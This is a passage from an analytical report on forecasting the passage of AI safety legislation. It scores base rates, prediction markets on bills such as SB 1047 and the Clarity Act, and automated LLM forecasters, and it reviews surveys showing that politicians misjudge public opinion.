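The 41% is still too high as an estimate for a frontier AI statute. Most of the 98 issues concerned changes to existing programmes, such as payment rates under Medicaid, and a new system of regulation is a bigger change. The figure also includes changes made by agencies and presidents, which would count as enactment only under a loose definition.

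The best predictor that Baumgartner and colleagues found was the president's position. The administration was pushing for change on 12 issues, and seven of them saw significant change within two years. It was defending the status quo on 18, and one of them did. That leaves nine significant changes among the other 68. These counts are enough to work out how much a forecaster gains from knowing only where the White House stands:

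| Forecast of significant change within two years | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% for all 98 issues | 0.173 |
| 17% for all 98 issues | 0.143 |
| 58%, 6% or 13%, depending on the administration's position | 0.119 |

Predictions based only on the president's position, which newspapers report, score about 17% better than the base rate. The three percentages come from the same 98 issues scored in the table, so the gain would be smaller on new issues. Presidents may also prefer to back proposals that would pass anyway.

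Little else helped predict outcomes. The side with more money won about half the time, so this sample gives little support to the expectation that the AI industry's budget will decide which safety measures become law. The researchers' full statistical model explained only a small part of the variation in challengers' success after two years and hardly any after four. They called the search for single factors that predict change "a fool's errand", and Baumgartner (2008) admitted in the lecture slides *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* that the models "don't work very well".

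When policy did change, it usually changed significantly (27 of 40 changes). This fits poorly with the compromise model, which predicts an outcome between the players' positions. In Washington, advocates of change often got nearly everything or nothing. A panel that expects a mild federal audit rule because it is the middle ground may therefore be wrongly assuming that Congress compromises as European legislatures do.

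Federal AI law is hard to forecast far ahead because it depends heavily on the president's position, which can change. In early 2025, a panel could reasonably have put frontier safety rules among the issues the administration opposed, and policy changed significantly within two years on one in 18 (6%) of such issues. By the summer of 2026, the administration was itself deciding which models could stay on the market. The 6% was a sound estimate on the assumption that the administration opposed the rules.

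### Short horizons and live bills

Specialists can fairly object that tests with long horizons or disguised conflicts don't let them use what they know. A congressional staffer may know that the chair has promised a vote in March, that two senators want a clause removed, and that the sponsor will accept this. Such knowledge is very useful for a month or two, but it won't help her predict what the world will look like in ten years.

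The Supreme Court project offers some evidence that experts have an advantage when the outcome depends on legal details. The experts were clearly better than the model on cases about judicial power, which were mostly about narrow questions of procedure. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, about whether a company could move a worker's lawsuit from a state court to a federal one, all three experts correctly predicted that the justices would uphold the lower court 9–0, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. There were only eight cases of this kind, but a plausible explanation is that the answer depended on details of the statute that were missing from the six facts the model used. A bill's passage can depend on similar details, such as whether a preemption clause covers laws that states have already passed.

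Another reason to consult people is that good statistics are lacking. Animal Ask, a research group that advises animal advocates, concluded in *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying* that campaigners couldn't learn from the academic literature what difference lobbying makes. It recommended exploring expert judgment and panels of superforecasters instead. There is even less literature on AI safety law.

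Forecasts improve as a vote approaches, including those of Nay's model of congressional bills. A specialist who correctly predicts the fate of a bill that has just left committee may be repeating what is already clear from the public record. To test whether the specialist adds anything, a researcher would have to record her probability for each pending bill on a given date, along with those from a bill model and the base rate, and score all three when the session ends. Prediction markets and forecasting platforms come closer to this test because they publish dated probabilities on pending bills.

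In the meantime, panels could make better use of what their members know. An organiser could ask where the committee chairs, the White House and the largest AI companies stand on a specified audit rule, and how much each cares, instead of asking whether mandatory audits are feasible. Outsiders could check many of these answers against votes and public statements within months, long before any law passes or fails.

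The answers would go out of date quickly in AI policy. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed an audit mandate that many people would have expected them to fight, and the White House reversed itself within weeks of seeing one model. If a similar shock moved the light-touch governments in the EU example from 0 to 60, the predicted rule would jump from 43 to 73, well past a yearly audit, with every other position unchanged. An organiser who had collected positions would know which one to ask about again, but an organiser with only a single feasibility rating from before the shock would have to start over.

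## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms on pending laws

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract on an audit bill costs 20 cents. Someone who gives the bill a 30% chance expects to gain 10 cents by buying one, and someone who gives it 10% expects to gain by selling. Their trades move the price until nobody expects enough profit from trading further. People read a price of 20 cents as a 20% chance. Polymarket and Kalshi run such markets with real money, and Manifold mostly with play money. Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading contracts, and the site pools these into one forecast that gives recent entries more weight.

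All four publish a probability, a deadline and a written rule for settling the question, so anyone can score them afterwards. Expert commentary rarely allows this. In September 2025, AI Safety Newsletter wrote in *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* that SB 53 "seems more likely to be signed into law" than its predecessor, because SB 53 required only transparency and followed the advice of the governor's working group. Newsom signed it, but the prediction is hard to score because "more likely" than a bill he had vetoed could mean 20% or 95%.

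*Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets* (Meng, 2014) gives two conditions under which a market's price equals its traders' average belief. Traders must have logarithmic utility, which is a particular attitude to risk, and their wealth must be unrelated to their beliefs. If the second condition fails, the price is an average weighted by wealth. For example, if a trader with $9,000 gives a bill a 10% chance of passing and a trader with $1,000 gives it 60%, the plain average is 35% but the price will be near 15%. With other common attitudes to risk, the price stays close to the average belief if traders are cautious, they don't disagree too much, and the price is between 20 and 80 cents. Most frontier AI bills would trade below that range.

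### The Waxman-Markey climate bill

The most thoroughly studied prediction market on a pending law is Intrade's contract on the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission allowances. The bill's prospects peaked in the summer of 2009, around the time the House passed it on 26 June, and then mostly declined for a year. They improved in November 2009, when the Republican senator Lindsey Graham joined the effort in the Senate, but worsened after the Copenhagen climate talks failed to produce a binding agreement and Scott Brown's election ended the Democrats' filibuster-proof majority. Graham withdrew his support on 23 April 2010, and the Senate dropped the bill on 22 July.

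Few people traded the contract, so Meng checked whether its price was informative by comparing it with the stock market, where far more money was at stake. If the contract rises by 10 cents on a day when a coal company's shares fall by 0.5% relative to the market, this implies that certain enactment would lower the shares by 5%. Meng added up such estimates and found that the law would have cut the value of listed US companies by $150 billion, or about 1%. He relied on days with heavy trading and major political news, and tested whether a few large traders were driving the result.

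Share prices also reflected details of the bill. Manufacturing sectors that used enough energy to qualify for free allowances gained relative to those just below the threshold. The bill would have let companies trade with the European carbon market from 2012, and European carbon prices for 2012 reacted to the contract differently from those for 2011. Investors evidently understood what was in the bill, and the contract's price moved with something they cared about. But these tests only measure changes in the price, and the accuracy of a forecast depends on its level. A contract that always traded 15 cents too high would have passed them just as well.

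Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, then combined these estimates with lobbying records. Companies that expected to gain from the bill spent more on lobbying than those that expected to lose, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. The researchers put the bill's chances at 55% without lobbying and 42% with it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago. *Political lobbying and climate policy*, from the Santa Barbara research group emLab, values this 13-point drop at $60 billion in expected climate damage. All these figures depend on a game-theoretic model of lobbying as well as on the market.

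The bill failed, so the market-based estimate of 42% gets a Brier score of 0.176, where lower is better. A forecaster who knew only that the House had passed the bill would have given it about 36%, based on figures for Congress as a whole, and scored 0.130. One failed bill isn't enough to tell which forecast was better, but the market-based estimate was within about six points of one based on a simple count of past bills, despite a year of detailed news.

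### Forecasts on state AI laws

California's SB 1047 attracted more betting than most state bills. According to trading data on the website Struct, 519 people traded about $554,000 on Polymarket's question of whether it would become law by 30 September 2024. Forecasts on Manifold varied widely while the bill was waiting for Governor Newsom's decision. At one point traders thought a veto was about as likely as not. At another point, the prices in *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* were 77% for a veto, 17% for a signature and 6% for letting the bill become law unsigned.

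The 50% price puzzled people in a LessWrong forum thread, *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, which began by noting that governors veto only about 15% of bills. One respondent thought 50% far too low because Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had denounced the bill, which was very unusual for a state bill. He put a veto at about 80%. Another put it at 60%. Newsom's veto allows all of these forecasts to be scored:

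| Forecast | Chance of becoming law | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Usual veto rate of 15% | 85% | 0.72 |
| Manifold, with a veto at about 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Respondent who put a veto at 60% | 40% | 0.16 |
| Manifold, with a veto at 77% | 23% | 0.05 |
| Respondent who put a veto at 80% | 20% | 0.04 |

The usual veto rate gave the least accurate forecast because it covers hundreds of bills that nobody powerful opposed. In this case, traders and forum members were right to use information that the rate leaves out.

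The respondent at 60% also described his Manifold position as largely "an emotional hedge" and said he would otherwise have placed much smaller bets in the same direction. Someone who wants a bill to pass can bet against it, so that a veto at least pays out. Such bets move the price away from what people believe. A company that would lose money under an audit law could hedge on a larger scale by buying "yes" contracts.

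Small differences in wording changed which outcomes counted. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* resolved as "no". Its rule, as Manifold copied it for a market on the same question, required the governor to sign the bill, which, read literally, excludes a bill that becomes law unsigned. The copied market should therefore have traded near 17%, the chance of a signature, but it traded at 23%, the chance of the bill becoming law with or without one. Its traders either missed the distinction or didn't think a gap of a few percentage points was worth correcting for play money.

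Another problem is how to count a weakened bill. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* would have counted a "substantively similar" version but not one so gutted that it did essentially nothing, and the person who wrote the question would have decided which it was. A separate question, Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law*, counted only a law that kept the requirement for a "kill switch" to shut down a dangerous model. Asking separate questions is the better design because a reader can use both prices to estimate how likely the bill is to pass and how likely the strict clause is to survive. For Illinois, a similar pair could have asked about any yearly audit, which would have resolved "yes", and about an audit against standards set by the state, which would have resolved "no".

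Only a few other AI questions have resolved. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 47% at one point and resolved "yes" on 4 October 2025, five days after Newsom signed SB 53. It had only 17 traders. Its rule requires a law on "AI safety or AI regulation" in one place and a law focused primarily on AI safety in another, so a deepfake law might have met the first condition but not the second. A related question about whether New York would have an AI safety bill in 2025 stood at 24%, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December.

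Three questions can't show whether these crowds forecast AI laws well. Using the 26% price on the question about the session for SB 1047 and 47% for California's 2025 question, the average Brier score is 0.17, better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Adding New York at 24%, and assuming that Hochul's signature counted as a "yes", raises the average to 0.31, which is worse than always saying 50%. A proper test would score forecasts for several dozen bills at the same intervals before the outcome, such as 90, 30 and 7 days, since forecasts improve as a vote approaches.

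### Federal AI laws

Forecasts on federal AI law are even scarcer. Dated prices are hard to find for the 2025 moratorium on state laws, federal preemption, and the three frontier AI proposals before Congress in December 2026. Polymarket had a question on whether the United States would enact an AI safety bill before 2027. Orrery's *The market moved*, an automatic alert about price changes, reported that the question's price had fallen seven points in a day, to 23 cents. Total trading on the question was $151.51.

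At that volume, one person with $50 could have caused the whole drop. Traders may have been reacting to new information, as the alert suggested, but a price like this is closer to one person's opinion than to a consensus. Even so, if no such law passes by the end of the year, the 23% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.053, compared with 0.0001 for a forecast of about 1%, based on the record of AI bills in Congress. The question may have been more likely to resolve yes than any one bill was to pass, since any "AI safety bill" would count if credible news reports agreed that it was one.

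### The Clarity Act

Thousands of investors closely follow the Clarity Act, a federal bill on how the United States classifies and regulates digital assets, and its odds of becoming law in 2026 fell sharply during the year. They stood at 82% in February, according to CryptoDesk's *CLARITY Act Odds Collapse to 13% Ahead of the Sept 15 Vote* (2026), and had fallen to about 25% by 24 August, according to Tupikova's *The CLARITY Act Comes Down to Seven Democrats on 15 September* (2026). CryptoDesk's report of 1 September put them at 13%. Francis's *CLARITY Act Odds Fall From 47% to 32% Across Senate Ladder* (2026) put them at 19% on 15 September, the day the Senate was due to vote on ending debate. By 10 October they were 5%, according to a Polymarket post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026). The earlier figures come from small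 sites that cover cryptocurrency and gambling, so they may be a few points off, but they agree that the odds fell from a peak of 82%.

| Date in 2026 | Chance of becoming law | Score if the bill fails | Score if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 82% | 0.672 | 0.032 |
| 24 August | about 25% | 0.063 | 0.563 |
| 1 September | 13% | 0.017 | 0.757 |
| 15 September | 19% | 0.036 | 0.656 |
| 10 October | 5% | 0.003 | 0.903 |

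If the bill fails, the February price will score about 270 times worse than the October one, but it may still have been reasonable at the time. In a well-calibrated market, today's price equals the average of the possible later prices. Suppose a bill at 82% will either fall to 5% at some point or become law without ever falling that far. If x is the chance of the fall, then 0.82 = 0.05x + (1 − x), so x is about 19%. Roughly one in five bills that trade at 82% should therefore collapse like this. Checking whether the true figure is one in five or one in two would require the histories of many such bills. Collecting only the peaks would be a mistake, because every bill that fails had a highest price, and that price always looks too high in hindsight.

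Traders cut the bill's chances by more than two thirds despite the president's support. Tupikova notes that the White House had set a deadline and that Trump had called the bill very powerful. The seven Democrats in her headline reflect the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate. An AI bill would need 60 votes too, so a change in the White House's position may have less effect on a statute than it had on export controls.

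Kalshi traders gave a 91% chance that senators would vote on the bill before October and a 13% chance that it would become law. These prices are consistent because a bill can easily get a vote and lose, though CryptoDesk described them as a paradox. Two weeks later, Francis reported Polymarket prices of 53% for a Senate majority and 19% for enactment in 2026. If the bill needed a Senate majority to become law, these prices put its chance of enactment after getting one at about 36% (19/53).

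### Distant deadlines and measures nobody has proposed

Prediction markets are weakest at forecasting five to ten years ahead, the period RAND's panel considered. Suppose a contract on a federal audit law settles in five years and everyone agrees that the law has a 2% chance. A "no" contract then pays 98 cents on average, but a trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere will pay only 0.98 / 1.04⁵, or about 81 cents, for it today. Because a "yes" and a "no" together always pay $1, the "yes" can trade at 19 cents without anyone having a reason to bet against it. Paying interest on traders' stakes removes this problem, but not every platform does. Nearly certain bets are unattractive even over short periods. In the last recorded trades on SB 1047, one Polymarket user put up about $500 to win 50 cents.

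Questions also tend to appear only after a bill has attracted attention. The Manifold market on Newsom's options opened after both chambers had passed the bill, so it forecast only one man's decision about a finished text. Comparing its accuracy with that of RAND's panel would be unfair to the panel, because the hardest things to predict had already happened. A platform could make a fair comparison possible by asking whether any US state will require yearly independent audits of frontier developers by a given date. But someone has to think of the question, and enough people have to be interested in trading on it for the price to be reliable.

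### Automated forecasters

AI systems can answer questions that too few people would trade on, and they already forecast well in 2025. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 language models news summaries and 464 Metaculus questions about events in the second half of 2024. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135. Earlier research found that human crowds scored 0.149 and 0.121, but on different questions. Metaculus's paid forecasters, chosen for their strong records, still did significantly better than the models.

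Lu scored politics questions separately, and o3 scored 0.120 on them, better than its overall result. The example questions are about when Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would debate and whether their approval ratings would pass a threshold. Questions took an average of 38 days to resolve. The result is good evidence of how well o3 predicts campaign news over a month or so, but little evidence of how well it would predict whether a committee will take up an audit bill next year.

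Lu projects that models will match the expert forecasters before May 2027. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that an AI system built at the investment firm Bridgewater did as well as superforecasters, who are elite human forecasters, on a different set of questions, a standard test called ForecastBench. Several copies of a model search the news independently and each give a probability. A supervising model then looks for points on which they disagree, runs further searches to settle them, and produces a single forecast. Asking a model only to read all the forecasts and choose a final number had worked worse than averaging them, because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

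The system was slightly less accurate than market prices on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. Its forecasts combined with the prices were more accurate than the prices alone, so it had found information that the traders hadn't fully used. There should be much more of this unused information in a market with 17 traders. Both studies used models well behind the best available in December 2026, so their results probably understate what automated forecasters can do now.

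Alur and colleagues describe a tendency for language models to give probabilities too close to 50%, such as about 60% when the true probability is 85%. This would be especially harmful in forecasting legislation. If a model gives each of 100 bills a 10% chance and four pass, its Brier score is 0.042, slightly worse than the 0.040 it would get by giving every bill a 0% chance. Alur and colleagues correct for this with Platt scaling, a formula fitted to past forecasts that in practice pushes probabilities away from 50%.

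Even when a model's training data ends before a vote, a search engine can reveal the result by returning an article written afterwards. Lu had a news service leave out later articles, and for 130 of the questions collected the news on the day each question opened. Alur and colleagues also ran their system on live markets, where nobody could know the answer yet. Researchers could do the same with pending bills. An automated forecaster could estimate every month whether each of RAND's 11 categories would become law in each of the 50 states. That makes 550 questions, far more than any panel would answer, though someone would still have to write a rule for settling each one.

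## Surveys of how legislators and policy professionals read the public

Legislators vote partly on what they think their voters want, so a forecast of a vote on an AI bill has to account for those beliefs, even when they are mistaken. Political scientists have found large gaps between politicians' beliefs about public opinion and the results of opinion surveys on issues such as guns and health care. An expert may be right to give a bill a low feasibility rating, but if the bill would fail only because legislators wrongly think it is unpopular, it could pass once they learned otherwise.

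### Comparing beliefs with opinion in each district

Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 US state politicians, both sitting legislators and candidates, in 2012 and 2014. They asked each politician what percentage of people in their district would agree with statements on nine issues in total. Most of the statements came almost word for word from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study (CCES), a national survey that asked 56,200 people about the same policies in 2014.

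Even a survey of that size has few respondents in any one state legislative district. The researchers dealt with this in two ways. In the simpler one, they scored each respondent 1 for supporting a policy and 0 for opposing it, subtracted that score from the local politician's estimate, and averaged the differences nationwide. If politicians typically guess 80% in districts where 60% agree, the average difference is 20 points. A dozen respondents are too few to measure the gap in a single district, but sampling errors largely cancel across hundreds of districts.

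The other method, multilevel regression and poststratification, estimates support in each district. Researchers fit a statistical model to the whole national sample to estimate how support varies with age, race, education, gender and place. They then apply those rates to census counts of each district's residents. In a simplified example, if 70% of graduates and 50% of everyone else support a rule, estimated support in a district where 40% are graduates is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58%.

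The two methods gave very similar results. The table shows errors from the first, in percentage points. The last two issues come from the 2012 survey.

| Policy | Actual support | Politicians' average estimate | Democrats' error | Republicans' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −32 | −42 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −13 | −26 |
| Abortion always legal | 55% | 46% | −6 | −15 |
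| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | −2 | −15 |
| Legal status for some undocumented immigrants | 46% | 37% | −6 | −13 |
| Police may question suspected undocumented immigrants | 38% | 50% | +8 | +18 |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% | −3 | +13 |
| Universal healthcare | 57% | 43% | −7 | −21 |
| Abolishing all federal welfare programmes | 9% | 32% | +16 | +30 |

On average, politicians overestimated how conservative their voters were on all nine issues, and Republicans made larger errors than Democrats on every one. Politicians' estimates of support did rise with actual support, so those in liberal districts knew their voters were more liberal than most. In forecasting terms, the estimates showed some discrimination but poor calibration.

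Part of the error may come from caution, since people who don't know a percentage tend to guess near the middle. That would push guesses above the 9% for abolishing welfare even without political bias, but it can't explain the estimate for assault rifles, which fell on the wrong side of 50%.

A poll may also be the wrong standard for judging politicians' guesses. In November 2016, Maine's voters rejected a measure extending background checks to private gun sales by 52% to 48%, and Nevada's approved a similar one by less than a percentage point. Yet Broockman and Skovron estimated that more than 70% of people in every state legislative district supported background checks. The politicians' average guess of 48% was far below that estimate but close to the vote these measures received after months of campaigning by their opponents. AI companies could similarly reduce support for an audit requirement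 by campaigning against it.

Even if this objection holds, some of the estimates must be wrong. In districts where both the Democratic and the Republican candidate answered, they described the same voters differently, so at least one of them must have been wrong whichever standard applies.

### Congressional staff

Congressional staff often know what a committee chair has promised, but they can still misjudge what voters think. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed 101 chiefs of staff and legislative directors in August 2016, with a response rate of about 10%. Over 80% of respondents called constituents' opinions or communications extremely or very important to the advice they gave, yet 91% underestimated local support for background checks and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide.

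Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, and nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it. Within each party, staffers' estimates mostly had no detectable relationship with actual opinion in their district or state, but with around 50 staffers from each party, the survey could easily have missed a weak relationship.

Staff judged their constituents' opinions less accurately when their own opinions differed from those of their constituents, or when they had more contact with corporate and conservative groups. Working for a member in a close race made little difference. In an experiment, staff were more likely to see a letter as representative of their constituents' views if it came from a business than if it came from an ordinary resident. If they treat letters about AI the same way, a company's objection to an audit rule may influence them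 both as lobbying and as evidence of what voters think.

### Why politicians misread their voters

Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians hear disproportionately from conservatives. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to have contacted their member of the House. Gun owners were nearly twice as likely as the general public to contact officials, and those who belonged to the National Rifle Association were nearly four times as likely. This fits the especially large error politicians made in estimating public support for background checks.

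Sweden allows a fuller test because more than 90% of its members of parliament (MPs) answered each survey. Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, compared 22,373 of the MPs' answers from 1985 to 2006 with surveys of voters. The MPs said whether most of their party's voters supported various policies, and they were right 73% of the time. When the party's white-collar voters disagreed with its majority, MPs were 12 percentage points less likely to identify the majority correctly. There was no such effect when less privileged voters disagreed with the majority. MPs seem to have heard from better-off voters and assumed that the party's other voters agreed with them.

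MPs' own opinions mattered much more. In the model, an MP who agreed with the majority of the party's voters had a 90% chance of identifying their view, while an MP who disagreed had a 52% chance, about the same as guessing at random. Psychologists call this projection, meaning that people assume others think as they do. The same pattern would appear if MPs adopted opinions that they wrongly believed their voters held, but Pereira thinks this is less likely because politicians' views are relatively settled and their own opinions come to mind more easily than guesses about other people's.

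Pereira also ran an experiment in which 2,917 local officials in Switzerland predicted support in their municipality for two upcoming referendums. Comparing their predictions with the actual votes avoided the problem with polls. Officials encouraged to think about a broader range of voters were 4 to 9 percentage points more likely to predict the majority correctly. Warning officials against assuming that voters shared their views reduced how much they overestimated support for their own side, but didn't make them better at predicting which side would win.

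### Politicians in other countries

For *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. They asked each to predict the result of a representative poll on about eight current proposals, then compared the predictions with the poll. The 488 who estimated national or regional opinion were wrong about which side had the majority 29% of the time. Most of these mistakes were on questions where at least 60% of the public took one side.

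Politicians' estimates of the percentage in favour were off by an average of 17.6 points, compared with 20.9 for ordinary citizens who did the same task. Random guesses would have been off by about 30. Politicians therefore know something about public opinion, but only slightly more than citizens do.

In *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023) used the same interviews to study the direction of the errors. Of the politicians interviewed, 81% thought the public was more conservative than it was, with the share ranging from 64% in French-speaking Belgium to 92% in Canada. Unlike in the American findings, right-wing politicians did not consistently make larger errors than left-wing ones, and conservative citizens were not generally more likely to contact politicians, so the American explanation doesn't seem to apply.

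Immigration was an exception. Canadian and German politicians thought the public more liberal on it than it was, while Belgian and Swiss politicians made the opposite mistake. The conservative bias may therefore not apply to AI. Legislators may underestimate the popularity of an audit mandate if they think of it as left-wing regulation of business, but may not if they associate it with national security or protecting children.

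### Washington professionals and AI panels

Most experts on AI panels are unelected. *The people think what I think* (Furnas and LaPira, 2024) surveyed people much like them, including lobbyists, civil servants, journalists and others who influence policy without standing for office. An earlier report by Furnas and LaPira, *Political Elites Are More Supportive of Progressive Policies Than the Average Voter* (2021), apparently used the same survey to compare the views of over 3,500 such people with those of likely voters. The progressive polling group Data for Progress published that report.

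In the Niskanen Center's 2024 podcast interview *Elites misperceive the public*, Furnas said that respondents who strongly supported a policy overestimated its popularity by about 12 points, and those who strongly opposed one underestimated its popularity by about as much. The effect hardly varied with party or profession. Baldwin, Becker and colleagues re-examined the study in *A comment on "The people think what I think"*, found the results largely robust, and put the errors at about ten points.

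The study found no overall conservative bias. Furnas suspects that elected politicians hear from constituents who are older, better off and more conservative than average, while lobbyists and think-tank researchers rarely hear from constituents. He also acknowledges that the ten policies, most of which Democrats favoured, may have affected the result. There were also exceptions to projection, with both Democrats and Republicans overestimating support for a carbon tax and underestimating support for a wealth tax.

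Furnas mentions that unelected professionals care about public opinion partly because it helps them judge whether their recommendations are feasible. This suggests that projection affects feasibility ratings, but in an unexpected direction. An expert who strongly favours mandatory audits should overestimate public support for them, and therefore overestimate their feasibility. RAND's panel rated audits among the least promising measures, and projection could contribute to that only among members who disliked audits. The European panel wanted global governance far more than it expected to get it, so projection doesn't explain those experts' pessimism.

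Experts can also mispredict a vote by relying on their own estimate of public support instead of legislators' estimates. An expert who believes that 80% of people support audits may conclude that Congress will act, even if most members believe the figure is 45%. She needs the members' figure to predict the vote, although hers may be more accurate. A panel that asks experts only about feasibility can't show which figure they had in mind.

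### What legislators have said about AI

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. Only about 2% of those invited took part, so the percentages are a rough guide to legislators' views before ChatGPT. The survey covered legislators' own views, not their guesses about what their voters thought.

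Support was much lower for specific proposals than for general ones. Nearly all the legislators (96%) supported the careful management of AI, and 65% said it was better to start regulating now than to wait. But only 45% would support requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products, the second most popular kind of law on the list. Formal government regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans.

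Polls of the public have the same weakness. A campaign group that asks whether companies should manage AI carefully will find overwhelming support, and it can then cite the result as support for an audit bill that respondents weren't asked about. An industry group can instead ask whether people want rules that slow innovation. A poll is more informative if it describes the bill and mentions a drawback. For example, the CCES question on universal healthcare said that taxes might rise, and 57% still supported the policy.

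Jacobson and colleagues also studied four episodes of state lawmaking on AI, in which who voted for a bill often depended on how its requirement was worded. In 2019, Idaho's legislature considered a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial. The original version required proof that the software was free of bias, and opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem at all. The sponsor changed the bill to require only that the public could inspect the software's data and documents, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

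A 2019 Illinois law passed with support from both parties because it only required employers to tell applicants that AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. In 2021 the legislature added a requirement to report the race of applicants and hires, and some Republicans voted against it even though it had no enforcement provisions.

The researchers expected bipartisan agreement to weaken as lawmakers turned to tougher measures. The Illinois audit law of 2026 doesn't fit that expectation, since it passed the state House 110–0, though it lets companies write the safety rules that auditors check them against. Four episodes can't establish a general pattern, especially since the researchers chose only bills that had passed. They are still a reason to doubt any single feasibility rating for "AI regulation", because small changes to a requirement turned a partisan fight into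 a unanimous vote.

If legislators project their own views onto voters as Swedish MPs do, those who favour regulating AI will tend to think their voters agree. A legislature that already favours regulation may therefore overestimate public support for it, and this mistake would help an AI bill. To test this, researchers would need to ask legislators to estimate support for a specific AI rule and compare their answers with polls in their districts.

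### When a pessimistic forecast depends on a mistake

A mistake about public opinion can decide a vote if legislators share it. Suppose a 100-member legislature is considering an audit bill. Average support across the districts is 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Members vote for the bill if they think most of their voters want it. If they all judge their voters' support accurately, 98 vote for it. If they all underestimate support by 15 points, only 16 do. A forecaster could then correctly predict that the bill will fail and still misidentify the cause as public opposition or institutional obstacles.

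Parties, donors and conscience also influence how members vote. The last column of the table assumes that only a third of members follow what they think their voters want, and that 30% of the others support the bill regardless of what voters think. All the numbers are invented.

| Average support that members perceive | Votes if all follow perceived opinion | Votes if a third do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (accurate) | 98 | 53 |
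| 52.5% | 69 | 43 |
| 45% | 16 | 25 |

Correcting the mistake still more than doubles the vote in the last column, but the bill gets only a bare majority, short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the US Senate. The argument about mistaken beliefs therefore depends on how many members would change their votes.

Broockman and Skovron cite research on US House votes from 2008 to 2016, which found that Democrats sided with the majority of their constituents 69% of the time and Republicans 52%. The Republican figure is close to chance. Republicans also misread public opinion the most, so they may have been trying to follow it, but many of their votes could also reflect other influences.

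The congressional staff survey offers a rough test of whether public support predicts which proposals become law. Four of its five proposals had the support of at least half the public in every district or state in the study: background checks, carbon dioxide limits, a higher minimum wage and infrastructure spending. Of these, only infrastructure spending had passed. The Senate had rejected background checks two months before the survey, Congress had voted to weaken carbon dioxide regulation the previous December, and the federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 for years afterwards.

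Nearly all the Republican staffers also underestimated public support for infrastructure spending, but that didn't stop the bill. Unlike the other three measures, it had the backing of much of the business community, including the US Chamber of Commerce. Gun manufacturers, fossil fuel companies and employers had each fought one of the others. Four issues are too few to prove anything, but the comparison suggests that AI companies' positions are worth watching at least as closely as the polls. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit bill, which makes it look more like the infrastructure bill than background checks.

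### Whether better information changes votes

Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a single poll of constituents, or a few dozen calls from them, changed how legislators voted on particular upcoming bills.

Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter had much less success with general information. In two field experiments, reported in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), they invited 2,346 state legislators to consult an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, built from the CCES. Despite extensive efforts to reach them, only 11% opened it, and those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards. Legislators presumably pay more attention to a poll that bears on next week's vote than to a collection of data on many issues.

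Politicians who accept a correction about their constituents may still not change their minds about policy. Adam Thal, whose research is featured on the Niskanen Center podcast, found that politicians overestimated their constituents' financial difficulties and that correcting the mistake did little to change their opinions.

A forecaster shouldn't assume that legislators will correct a misreading of public opinion before they vote, so a pessimistic forecast that expects the misreading to persist is usually still the better bet. The size of the misreading matters more to a campaigner deciding what to work on. A panel could serve both by asking how many members would vote for a specific audit bill now, and how many would do so if each had just seen a reliable poll of their own district. A large difference between the answers would suggest that polling could improve the bill's prospects. Experts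 who like the bill would probably overstate the second number, since they are likely to overestimate how many voters agree with them.

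## Experiments on whether likely outcomes come to seem desirable

An expert who wants an audit law may overestimate its chances because she wants it. The influence could also run the other way: having decided that the law will never pass, she may start to think it wasn't such a good idea. Either influence would make measures that score high on feasibility score high on desirability too, but they distort different ratings. Wishful thinking inflates the feasibility ratings of popular measures. The opposite influence, which psychologists call rationalisation, lowers the desirability ratings of measures that look hopeless, so a government reading them would underestimate how much experts want those measures. (An expert may also have good reasons to recommend a weaker measure that can pass. The experiments here concern changes of opinion that people don't intend.)

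### Sour grapes and sweet lemons

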